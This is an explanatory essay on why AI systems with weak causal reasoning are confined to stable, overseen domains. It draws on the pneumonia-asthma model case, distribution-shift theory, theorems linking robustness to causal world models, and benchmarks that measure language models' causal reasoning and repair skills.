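# Restricting AI systems to stable domains under human oversight when their causal reasoning is limited

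## The argument for limits on where AI systems are used

Domain restriction means limiting an AI system to stated tasks, users, places and conditions. Developers of medical software and driverless cars rely on it because many AI systems predict well from past data but are weak at causal reasoning, or working out what an action or change would cause. The system usually runs only where its owners expect conditions to stay the same and where mistakes would do little harm, and a person checks whether the reasons behind its outputs still hold.

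*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that compared machine-learning methods for predicting whether a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death than pneumonia patients in general. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern appeared in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner.

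The most accurate model in the project was a neural network. On one dataset its AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. The team still rejected the network. The rule-based method had learned that asthma was protective, so the network almost certainly had too. The team knew several ways to repair that error, but they worried about errors they could not see. For instance, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women also got more aggressive treatment. Logistic regression had made the asthma mistake as well, but the team could fix it by changing a single weight.

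Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. The model showed the asthma pattern again, as well as two patterns the original team had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana's team suspected that these two had the same explanation, earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

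### Predicting and acting

As a prediction, the asthma rule was correct. It told a hospital how asthmatics fared under the care they were then getting. It became dangerous only as a guide to changing that care. The recorded death rate is an average over the kinds of care that patients received:

P(death | asthma) = Σ P(death | asthma, care = c) × P(care = c | asthma), summed over each kind of care c.

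Suppose, using invented figures, that 8% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25% die without it, and that hospitals give it to 95% of them. Their recorded death rate is then 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 25%, or about 8.9%. That is below the 10.9% death rate among all the patients in the real dataset, so a model trained on such records would rank asthmatics as safer than average. If the hospital relied on the model and sent them all home, 25% of them would die. This calculation assumes that the patients who got intensive care were otherwise like those who did not. If doctors chose the sickest patients for intensive care, the two percentages would understate its benefit. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, make the general point that the patients identified as low-risk in a retrospective study are the ones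 who received effective treatment, and they may not have been at low risk to begin with.

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The notation do(X = x) stands for an intervention, an action from outside the system that sets the variable X to the value x.

| Level | Question in the pneumonia case | Notation |
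|---|---|---|
| Association | How often do pneumonia patients with asthma die? | P(death \| asthma) |
| Intervention | How often would they die if the hospital sent them home? | P(death \| do(care = home), asthma) |
| Counterfactual | Would this asthmatic patient, who survived in intensive care, have died at home? | P(death under home care \| asthma, intensive care, survived) |

A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations, as the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains, but data about associations alone cannot settle questions about interventions or counterfactuals. More records or a larger model would not settle them either, which *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls a mathematical impossibility. For example, suppose a table lists only whether each patient had asthma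 and whether the patient died. The table could be exactly the same whether asthma protects people from pneumonia or intensive care protects people with asthma, yet the two explanations imply opposite decisions about sending asthmatics home. Choosing between them requires an experiment or an assumption about what causes what. In medicine, the experiment often cannot be run because it would mean withholding care from people who need it.

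### How conditions change

The hospital that acts on the asthma rule creates a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use. Here, X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automated vehicles and other engineered systems, distinguishes several kinds of shift, three of which matter most here.

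In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but the relation P(Y | X) does not. For example, a hospital may start to receive many more patients over 90. The relation between age and risk still holds, but the model may have been trained on too few such patients to learn it properly. Ullrich and colleagues regard this kind of shift as manageable where the inputs cause the outcome, because the mechanism that links them does not depend on how common each input is.

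In a target shift, the outcome rate P(Y) changes, but the patients who die and those who survive each look much as they did before. The model's risk estimates are wrong by a predictable amount. If the death rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the odds of death rise by a factor of 2.25, and a patient with a predicted risk of 30% has an actual risk of about 49%. Someone who knows the new rate can correct the estimates without retraining the model.

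Concept shift is the hard kind of distribution shift because the relation P(Y | X) itself changes. *Toward Causal-Visual Programming* (2025) gives the example of a variable that is correlated with fraud in one financial market but is irrelevant in another, or even negatively correlated with fraud there. Carol Kuntz gives a military example in *Help Wanted*, an article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. An algorithm has learned to identify enemy tanks from data about Russian tanks, but in a new operation a member of the US coalition is driving Russian tanks. The images look exactly like those in training, and the algorithm recognises the tanks as well as before, but their crews are now allies.

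The asthma rule is another example, except that the hospital itself would have caused the change by following the model. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, which Bakshi (2026) cites in *What General Intelligence Requires*. The critique, from 1976, holds that models estimated from historical data fail as guides to policy because the policy changes the relationships they were estimated from.

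### The argument in steps

Put together, these points give the usual case for domain restriction:

1. The system relies on relations in past data and cannot explain why they hold.
2. Those relations can change, sometimes because people act on the system's output.
3. When they change, the system may give no sign of it.
4. So people should use the system only where the relations rarely change, where errors are affordable, and where a person can notice that something has changed.

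Premise 3 is stronger than it looks, because an ordinary accuracy test would not expose the error in the asthma rule. Developers normally test a model on records held back from training, which come from the same hospitals and years as the training records. Asthmatics in those records did die less often, so the rule improves the model's score, and a corrected model would score slightly worse.

The step from the premises to the conclusion is weaker. Premises 1 to 3 establish that a system can fail without warning, but not that anyone can tell in advance which conditions will last, or that a person will see what the system misses. The pneumonia project only partly supports the second claim. People caught the asthma rule because the project happened to include a readable model as well as the unreadable neural network. A doctor who saw only the network's risk scores would have had much less evidence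 of the problem.

A system may also not need to meet all three conditions in step 4 at once. Kuntz accepts that a film recommendation service can go ahead despite real uncertainty about its mistakes, because a bad recommendation does so little harm. Stability hardly matters in such cases. All three conditions are needed together when errors do serious harm, and those are also the cases where people most want help.

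Versions of the argument appear in several fields that do not cite each other much. In medicine, Caruana and colleagues argue for having experts inspect and edit a model before it is used on patients. In control engineering, Ullrich and colleagues hold that where statistical relations vary, classical machine learning is reliable only under conditions like those in training. Kuntz wants generative AI kept out of final targeting and firing decisions, and wants soldiers to practise spotting when an operation breaks an algorithm's assumptions. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a similar argument with his stable-world principle, which holds that complex algorithms do best in well-defined, stable situations. In AI safety, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that a system may lack context that people in its place would have, and suggests remedies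 that include barring systems from some settings and deploying them in stages.

Three objections come up repeatedly:

- Limits forgo benefits: the pneumonia team gave up the model that was best at picking out the patients likely to die.
- People reason badly about causes too, and Caruana and colleagues warn that even a readable model tempts its readers to take correlations for causes.
- Newer systems may not have the weakness, in which case the better remedy is a more capable system, which the DeepMind paper counts as a major part of reducing mistakes.

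### Predictive models and language models

The force of the last objection depends on the kind of system. A predictive model such as the pneumonia network estimates risk from a patient's details and cannot be used to answer causal questions. A user can change "asthma" from yes to no and get a new number, but that number is the estimated risk for a different sort of patient. It does not predict what would happen to the original patient under different care. Premise 1 therefore holds for such a model by construction, however accurate its predictions become.

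Language models are different because they learn from text full of causal claims, including the claim that asthma is dangerous. That knowledge can expose a predictive model's errors. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 one graph from a readable pneumonia model like Caruana's and asked it to find anything surprising. The graph showed the risk of death falling at very high levels of creatinine, a waste product that normally signals failing kidneys. GPT-4 flagged this as counterintuitive and suggested that there were too few patients with such high levels, or that those patients received more aggressive care. The second explanation also accounts for the asthma error. A clinician rated GPT-4's answer accurate and potentially useful.

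A much larger test followed in November 2026. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone*, trained models on data from a large stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. In eight copies, the flaw was an asthma-type error that reversed the effect of a known risk factor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could see only the models' predictions. It found the reversed factor in 21 of 24 runs on these copies, and the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs overall.

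That is good evidence that a current language model can catch the mistake that started this argument, at least when asked to look for it. However, the prompt named the kinds of problem to report, and a script that Liu and Yang wrote for the task found all 24 flaws. Many of the language model's other reports were minor or mistaken, and 60% of its checkable reports failed the check that the researchers had fixed in advance. Recognising that a model contradicts the textbooks is a different skill from discovering causes, and the language model did far worse where medical knowledge could not guide it. Of the 601 unexpected relationships it drew from the unflawed models, 11% held up in later patients, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of variables.

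Researchers disagree about what such successes show. *Toward Causal-Visual Programming* describes language-model agents as associational machines, and Bakshi attributes their better scores on causal questions mainly to improved pattern completion over causal-sounding text. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found that strong models answer simple causal questions almost perfectly when someone else poses them, but that the best model succeeded in only 43% of cases when it had to investigate a failing system itself. Success on artificial tests may also not carry over to practice. *CausaLab* (2026), which presents one such test, warns against taking a good score as evidence that a system is ready for medical or policy use. For a language model, then, premise 1 should be tested on the task in hand, and passing a test on one kind of causal question is weak evidence about another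 kind.

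## Whether missing causal knowledge explains failure in new conditions

The first premise in the case for domain restriction is that AI systems rely on relations in past data without knowing why they hold. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* goes further and claims that any model with spurious features will fail when conditions change (distribution shift), but its proof supports a weaker conclusion. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that need not hold elsewhere. The proof defines it as a feature whose relation to the outcome differs in at least one environment, then shows that the model does worse in that environment. It does not establish whether a particular hospital's wards are such an environment, which the hospital needs to know when choosing a model.

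A theorem by two researchers at Google DeepMind supports the idea that missing causal knowledge explains failure in new conditions, but an experiment on 16 real prediction tasks appears to contradict it.

### A theorem about agents that cope with change

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked whether a system must learn what causes what in order to handle new conditions. They call the system an agent, but their set-up also covers ordinary predictive models, whose only decision is what to predict.

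In their decision task, the environment is a set of variables linked by cause and effect. The agent observes some of these variables and makes a decision, and a utility function scores the decision given the state of the environment. A policy is a rule that assigns decisions to observations. Its regret, δ, is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy:

δ = E[utility under the best policy] − E[utility under the agent's policy]

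Suppose a diagnostic model scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it is right 85% of the time at a hospital where the best possible model would be right 90% of the time, its regret there is 0.05.

Richens and Everitt then change the environment through local interventions. A local intervention, written do(V = f(V)), changes one variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. Examples are setting every patient's temperature to 37°C, adding one degree to every reading, and swapping yes and no in a record. They can also mix interventions at random, for example by giving a drug to 30% of patients. They use only local interventions because a researcher can define these without knowing which variables cause which, so the proof doesn't assume part of its own conclusion.

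The agent receives a description of each intervention but cannot retrain. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that related theorems also assume the agent knows which task or environment it faces. Real changes often come unannounced, but Richens and Everitt argue that an agent able to handle unannounced changes could also handle announced ones by ignoring the announcement. Handling unannounced changes therefore requires all the knowledge that handling announced ones does.

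The main result of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" is that if an agent decides optimally under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal model of its environment. The reconstruction covers every variable that affects the utility, including those the agent never observes.

### How the decisions reveal the causes

The method is to find the exact point at which the agent switches decisions. In one example, a disease may or may not be caused by exposure to a toxin, and an observer who does not know which is true watches an optimal agent decide whether to treat patients. The agent scores 1 for treating a sick patient or leaving a healthy one untreated, and 0 for a mistake. It knows which intervention is in force but has no information about individual patients.

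1. The observer specifies that every patient is exposed: do(exposure = yes). The agent treats, so more than half of exposed patients must fall ill, but the observer cannot yet tell how many.
2. The observer finds a second intervention that produces the opposite decision. Exposing everyone while preventing the disease, do(exposure = yes, disease = no), will do, because the agent then withholds treatment.
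3. The observer mixes the two, applying the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. If a fraction p of exposed patients fall ill, the fraction who are ill under the mixture is p × q. The agent should treat whenever that exceeds 0.5.
4. The observer varies q and sees the agent switch at q = 0.625. Therefore p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.
5. The observer repeats the procedure with do(exposure = no), this time mixing in an intervention that gives everyone the disease. Suppose the switching point now implies that 20% of unexposed patients fall ill.

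Exposure raises the risk from 20% to 80%, so it is a cause of the disease. If the two had only tended to occur together, for instance because poor housing led to both, the two calculations would have given the same risk.

The full proof repeats this for one variable after another, starting with the direct causes of the utility and working back to their causes. Real agents are not optimal, so a second theorem allows for some regret. The reconstructed model then contains errors, which grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and it may miss the weakest causal links. A third theorem shows, in the opposite direction, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

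The results depend on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the part of the environment that determines its utility. This fits a model that only makes a diagnosis, but not one whose output changes a patient's care. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions do change their environment.
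- No single policy is best in every environment. If one were, the agent could follow it blindly.
- The task is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as a task in which some variable changes the spread of outcomes but never their average.
- The changes are interventions on the existing variables. Entirely new variables and changes in how cases are selected fall outside the theorem.
- The agent does well under all of the interventions.

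The last assumption is by far the most demanding, and it determines what the theorem implies about a real system. A system that lacks causal knowledge must do badly under at least one intervention in the set, but the set is enormous and includes interventions no hospital will ever see, such as giving everybody the disease. The theorem does not identify which intervention causes the failure or how likely it is to occur. A system with no causal knowledge may therefore work well under every change it actually encounters.

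Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to a smaller set of changes would need only part of the causal model. This gives some support to domain restriction, because a system confined to fewer conditions needs less causal knowledge. It also means that a system's failure to understand causes is not enough to conclude that it will fail in a particular set of conditions.

### New goals and new environments

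A system may seem to understand its surroundings because it can do many different things in them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, examined how much that kind of flexibility requires. Their agent stays in one environment, which it can observe fully, and receives goals made up of a series of steps. They proved that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of these goals must have learned a model of what each action leads to. If P is the true probability that an action leads to some state, an observer can recover an estimate of P from the agent's behaviour with an error of at most

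√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of steps in a goal and δ is now the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For an event with a probability of 50% and an agent that matches the best possible success rate, the error is at most 10 percentage points for goals of 51 steps and 5 points for goals of 201 steps. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have learned such a model at all.

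Even a perfect model of this kind can leave out causes. Suppose a robot in a boiler room knows that opening a valve makes the pressure and the gauge reading rise together. That is enough for any goal it can reach with the valve. But if an engineer jams the gauge, the robot needs to know that the pressure moves the gauge, not the reverse. The probabilities it has learned may fit either explanation. Richens and colleagues conclude that handling new environments requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals.

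Anyone assessing a general-purpose system should distinguish the range of tasks it can do from how well it handles changed conditions. Success at a hundred tasks in one office is evidence about how the system will do on another task there, but much weaker evidence about how it will do after the office changes its procedures.

### Causal features on real data

If causal relations are more stable than others when conditions change, a model that uses only the causes of an outcome should generalize better to new conditions than one that uses every recorded variable. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting diabetes, unemployment, voting and death in hospital. Each dataset contained several domains, such as different groups of people, so they could train models in some domains and test them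 in others.

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of each task using published research and expert advice. In the diabetes task, education and past smoking counted as causal. Obesity and diet were "arguably causal", since they affect the risk of diabetes but a diagnosis also leads people to change how they live. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal, meaning diabetes contributes to them. They then trained about 42,000 models on the different sets of features, using methods that ranged from decision trees to neural networks.

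Models that used all the features were the most accurate, within the margin of error, on all 16 tasks, in both the old and new domains. They lost no more accuracy in new domains than models that used only causal features, and in seven tasks they lost significantly less. On the five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains, although the anti-causal features were of little use alone. Special methods for learning stable causal relations did no better than ordinary methods that used the arguably causal features.

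The one odd result also went against the causal view. When predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, models did better in new domains without the feature that recorded which skill the question tested, even though that feature is plainly a cause of getting the answer right.

The comparison put the strictly causal models at a disadvantage. Nastl and Hardt counted a feature as causal only if they were almost certain of it, which left five of 7,491 features in the task on hospital deaths. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome every time. Some of their poorer performance therefore came from discarding information, probably including real causes. The arguably causal set allows a fairer comparison, and the gap for that set was much smaller, as later figures from another group also suggest.

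Nastl and Hardt do not think they have refuted the theory. Under the theory, causal features give the best worst-case result if the data include all the causes, the causes always act in the same way, and the other features may change by any amount. They doubt that ordinary tabular data meet these conditions. In their simulations, causal features performed better only when the shift was strong.

### Causes that do not stay the same

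*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three of the datasets in which models using only causal features had lost by the widest margins to models using all features. It compared how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed from one domain to another. Many of the features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income data, had the relations that changed most, while many non-causal features had relations that changed little or not at all. A model with all the features therefore had more stable relations to draw on than a model with only those labelled causal.

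The reply is right that the experiment did not check whether the causal relations were stable before using them to test whether stability helps. Machlanski and colleagues suggest that some of the labels were wrong or that the data left out other causes. Either explanation would preserve the theory but make it harder to apply. If experts cannot find stable causes in well-known data about income and voting, someone assessing a commercial system will often be unable to do so either. Nastl and Hardt add that social scientists seldom expect causes to work the same way everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee, but much less so in California.

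*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) also attributes failure in new conditions to missing causes. If an unrecorded factor affects both the features and the outcome, and that factor varies from place to place, the relation between the recorded features and the outcome can vary too. For instance, eligibility rules for food stamps differ between US states. In one of the paper's simulations, the outcome rose with a feature within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learned the opposite relation. Adding a feature that is not a cause can help if it carries information about the missing factor.

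In a later presentation of this work, Reddy and colleagues compared the three sets of features using XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. Its accuracy in new domains was 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. Adding plausible causes produced almost all of the gain, and the remaining features contributed 0.3 points. With a simple neural network, the arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set, at 73.8% against 73.3%. These figures are a reason to read Nastl and Hardt's result as evidence against discarding features merely because their causal role is uncertain, rather than as evidence that shortcuts work better.

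Machlanski and colleagues also generated data in which an outcome was related to one causal feature and several non-causal ones. The model with all the features performed better when the non-causal relations stayed the same in the test data, but the causal model performed better when those relations reversed direction.

### A hospital habit

The invented disease from the theorem can show why both sides are right. Half of the patients have the disease. At every hospital, 80% of the sick were exposed to the toxin and 80% of the healthy were not. At the hospital that supplied the training data, doctors also tend to order a particular scan when they suspect the disease, and whether a patient had the scan matches whether they have the disease in 90% of cases. Exposure and the scan record are wrong independently of each other.

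When the scan record and exposure disagree, the scan record is usually right. It is right and exposure wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of all patients, while the opposite happens in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. Any method that maximises accuracy on these records will therefore produce a model that follows the scan record every time, regardless of exposure.

Now the model moves to a hospital where doctors order scans differently. The table gives the accuracy of three models.

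| Scan record agrees with the disease in | Model that follows the scan record | Model that uses only exposure | Best model for someone who knows the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of cases (training) | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 85% | 85% | 80% | 85% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 90% |

If the agreement falls to 85%, the model loses five points of accuracy but is still more accurate than the causal alternative. If most of Nastl and Hardt's tasks involved changes of about this size, that would explain their results. Below 80%, the model is less accurate than the causal alternative. At 50%, perhaps because the new hospital scans patients at random, it does no better than chance. Its stated confidence does not fall with its accuracy. When the scan record and exposure disagree, the model gives its answer a 69% chance of being right, but at this hospital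 it is right in only 20% of those cases.

The bottom row is the reversal that Machlanski and colleagues simulated. Swapping yes and no in the scan record is also one of Richens and Everitt's local interventions. Their agent would do very well here, because it would be told about the swap and could treat each yes as a no and each no as a yes. Knowing about a change helps more than dropping the shortcut, though dropping the shortcut protects a model against changes that nobody knows about.

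*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports a test in which models had to separate low handwritten digits from high ones in coloured images, and the link between colour and the right answer reversed after training. Colour matched the right answer in 90% of one set of training images and 80% of another, but in only 10% of the test images. Models trained the standard way scored 27.2% on the test. The best causal method scored 45.2%, a large improvement but still worse than guessing, so choosing a causal method did not make the system safe to use after such a change.

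*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular datasets for testing models under new conditions lack the shifts that make shortcuts harmful, which partly explains why ordinary training does well on them.

An average can also hide poor performance in a smaller group. In the example, an average agreement of 85% might mean 90% for five-sixths of the patients and 60% for the rest. The model would still score higher overall than the causal alternative, but 20 points lower in the smaller group. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports groups like this in widely used test data. Within them, models that were more accurate under the original conditions were less accurate under the new ones, and some of these groups made up more than half of the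 new data. Because the method searches for such groups, the results are better evidence that they exist than of how often a particular user would encounter them.

### Consequences for setting limits

Missing causal knowledge does not by itself justify forbidding a system's use, but it is a reason to look for the change that would break the system. In the example, the assessor must discover that the model depends on the scan record, then work out how far the relation between scans and disease can weaken before a simpler method would do better, which here is ten percentage points. Before switching the model on, a hospital could check its own records of confirmed cases and allow the model only where scans and disease agree in, say, at least 85% of cases, both overall and in each large group of patients. That threshold could then be included in the permitted domain, the written set of conditions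 in which the system may operate.

This is harder with a real model, which may use hundreds of features in combination, and the assessor may not discover the habit. The example also doesn't show how often relations move by ten points in practice. Nastl and Hardt note that accuracy typically drops significantly in a new domain, but the size of the drop has to be measured for each use.

Removing every feature that is not a proven cause is not a good substitute for such a limit. In the example, it lowers accuracy by ten points for as long as the habit lasts. On real data it may not give much protection, because the remaining causes can be unstable too. A model that its supplier calls "causal" should therefore still be tested where people will use it. Good results in several hospitals also don't prove that a shortcut is harmless, because all of those hospitals may share the same habit.

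The premise is strongest where people will use a model's output to change whatever produced the pattern. The asthma rule might have stayed accurate at many hospitals until one used it to decide who got intensive care. Nastl and Hardt name predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital as one of two tasks where causal methods may prove useful. When a model will guide such decisions, an assessor needs to know what causes the pattern before anyone acts on it, however accurate the model has been elsewhere.

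## Testing how well a system reasons about causes

How an assessor tests causal reasoning depends on the kind of system. A purely predictive model, such as the pneumonia network, does no causal reasoning, so the assessor has to examine the data it was trained on instead. A language model can answer causal questions and run experiments, so the assessor can observe how well it does both.

### Auditing a predictive model

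The audit starts with a list of the actions that the model's output will trigger. For each action, the assessor asks whether the training data show its effects. The same model can pass for one use and fail for another, as the pneumonia case illustrates:

| Use of the risk score | What the records would have to show | Do they show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a hospital's death rate with the rate expected for its patients | How often such patients die under the usual care | Yes, while the usual care continues |
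| Sending low-risk patients home | How often such patients die at home | Only if enough of them went home |
| Moving high-risk patients to intensive care | How much intensive care lowers their risk | Only if enough similar patients went without it |

An estimate of the death rate without intensive care is imprecise when few patients went without it. In the invented figures used earlier, hospitals gave intensive care to 95% of asthmatic patients, so a dataset of 1,000 such patients would include only 50 who did not receive it. If a quarter of those 50 died, the true death rate without intensive care could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 37%.

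The assessor also has to find out why those 50 patients got different care. The comparison is probably fair if the intensive-care unit happened to be full, but not if doctors judged the patients to be mild cases without recording why. The assessor should also check which outcome was recorded, because a model trained on deaths in hospital has no information about patients who went home and died there.

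When a use fails the audit, the hospital can run a trial or rule out that use and keep the others. Switching to a more accurate model would not help. *CausaLab* illustrates this with a simulated laboratory in which GPT-5.2 predicted the resonance frequency of a crystal. Working only from past measurements, GPT-5.2 was right 92% of the time, but its account of which properties affected which scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When it could also run experiments, that score rose to 0.80, but its accuracy fell to 80%.

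### The ACED benchmark

Language models need a different test, partly because they may already have read the right answer. Chen and colleagues designed ACED, a benchmark from October 2026, so that memory would be little help. Each test takes place in a simulated world, such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward, which runs on a causal model hidden from the language model. The controls have realistic names but random causal roles, so knowing about greenhouses does not reveal which control matters.

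In the main part of the benchmark, ACED-Repair, the output of a production system has dropped, and the language model must find out why and recommend a fix. The system has about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. Some controls, called levers, act on the cause of the problem, while others only relieve the symptoms, do harm or do nothing. The model has 32 turns to take measurements, run up to 15 experiments, analyse the data with code and submit an answer. Each experiment can set any combination of controls on a new batch of 400 units. To use earlier results, the model must rely on its own notes or run code on the stored data.

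In one greenhouse, for example, the irrigation system runs at about 12 pulses a day, far below the best setting of 25.6. This leads to a nutrient problem that damages the leaves and lowers the yield. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture also rise and fall with yield, but only because all three vary with the planting group, which is hidden from the model.

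The score for a recommended fix is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves. If U is the average true result, such as yield, then

B = (U(recommended fix) − U(no change)) / (U(best fix) − U(no change))

A harmful fix scores 0, and a fix passes if B is at least 0.9. The best irrigation setting raises the greenhouse's yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week, so a fix must raise it to about 1,005 to pass.

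The language model must also explain the fault by naming a signal that marks the hidden cause, listing the decoys (signals that correlate with the outcome but do not cause it) and giving the direction in which each lever works. The explanation score is the average over these items, and the pass mark is 0.8. In a world with one lever, a model that names the wrong signal can score at most two out of three, or 0.67, so it fails. Chen and colleagues accept an answer only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

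### Results on ACED

Chen and colleagues tested 12 language models on 54 repair worlds, six for each of nine causal structures. GPT-6 Astra gave acceptable answers in 43% of the worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models each scored below 4%.

Success varied greatly with the causal structure. The table shows how often the recommended fix passed, regardless of the explanation. The GPT figures are averages of three runs on the 54 worlds, while the Opus 5.5 figures come from one run on a larger set of 540.

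| Causal structure | Why a fix based on correlations can fail | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A signal that only accompanies the outcome looks like a cause | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Selection | The past records leave out some cases | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| Reversal | Past data suggest moving the control the wrong way | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Hidden cause | Only one control can reach the cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
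| Misleading measure | One control improves the reported result but not the real one | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Dose window | Both too little and too much fail | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Synergy | Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two causes | Each cause explains only part of the loss | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| Subgroups | A treatment helps one group and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

No model reliably handled the last two structures. GPT-6 Astra's 6% is one success in 18 attempts. The subgroup worlds were especially hard because they also contained a second cause. Opus 5.5 worked out the right treatment for each subgroup three times, but missed the second cause every time.

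Because the simulator can grade every experiment, Chen and colleagues could trace how far each attempt got. In their first runs, the two GPT-6 models tested a true lever in the helpful direction in almost 90% of worlds, but tried a complete working fix in only about half. Their incomplete fixes usually lacked a second control or the right dose. Opus 5.5 tested a lever in the helpful direction in only 44% of worlds. Across all 12 systems, models that tried a working fix nearly always recommended it, but only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the system knows why it worked, which matters if conditions later change.

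The results also depended on the set-up. When GPT-6 Astra had access to its full history instead of just its notes, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. Opus 5.5's rate rose from 17% to 30% when it could run 30 experiments. Results also varied by chance, with GPT-6.1 Sol scoring 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs on the same worlds.

The models did much better when someone else posed the question. In the second part of the benchmark, ACED-Query, nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of simple causal questions correctly in at least one set-up. On harder tasks, such as choosing a treatment that helps without harming a protected group, Opus 5.5 reached 94%. But success in one part did not predict success in the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 90% on the harder tasks but repaired almost nothing. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, scored between 41% and 77% on the harder tasks, depending on the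 set-up.

### What ACED compares the models with

A simple procedure did surprisingly well on the repair worlds. It ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions and then searches for the best dose. On the 540-world set it fixed 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Opus 5.5 and 8.3% for a procedure that picks controls at random. On the smaller set it came close to GPT-6 Astra's 53%. The comparison slightly favours the procedures because they keep all their data in memory. The correlation procedure also never fixed a world with two causes or subgroups. Still, an assessor who saw only GPT-6 Astra's score might credit the model with more causal skill than the task requires.

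ACED has no human baseline, so it cannot show whether an engineer with the same 15 experiments would do better. It also did not test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so its scores do not establish the limit of what language models can do. The models it did test could perform better in practice, because real controls have names that give useful clues, or worse, because the benchmark leaves out measurement error and effects that develop over time.

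### Other tests of causal reasoning

A benchmark from November 2026 also suggests that language models find it harder to choose experiments than to interpret them. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), models had to find the direct causes of an outcome by buying observations and experiments on a fixed budget. In the simpler of two settings, 94% of the errors whose source the researchers could identify came from the design of experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the exact set of causes in 14 of 15 cases when given data from controlled experiments, which change one variable and hold the others fixed, but in only nine when the experiments let the other variables change.

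Many models hardly ever ran controlled experiments on their own. Three of them did so when given written instructions, but still found the exact causes in only 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% without instructions. It scored much lower on ACED, possibly because that task is harder. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, every variable is visible and the model doesn't have to find a working repair. They also found that a model could be right without evidence, as when one of the weakest models had settled only 5% of the possible relationships but still named the exact causes in 33% of cases.

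*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses real policies instead of simulated worlds. Language models had to design a study of each policy's effects, drawing on a collection of 744 published social-science studies. On 74 studies published in 2025, the best single model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 out of 1 overall and 49.3% on choosing the statistical method. Of those 74 studies, 42 used the same method, which compares changes over time between places with and without the policy, so a system that always named that method would have matched 57% of the studies. But the marking treats the published design as correct, so a model could lose points for a different but valid design. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

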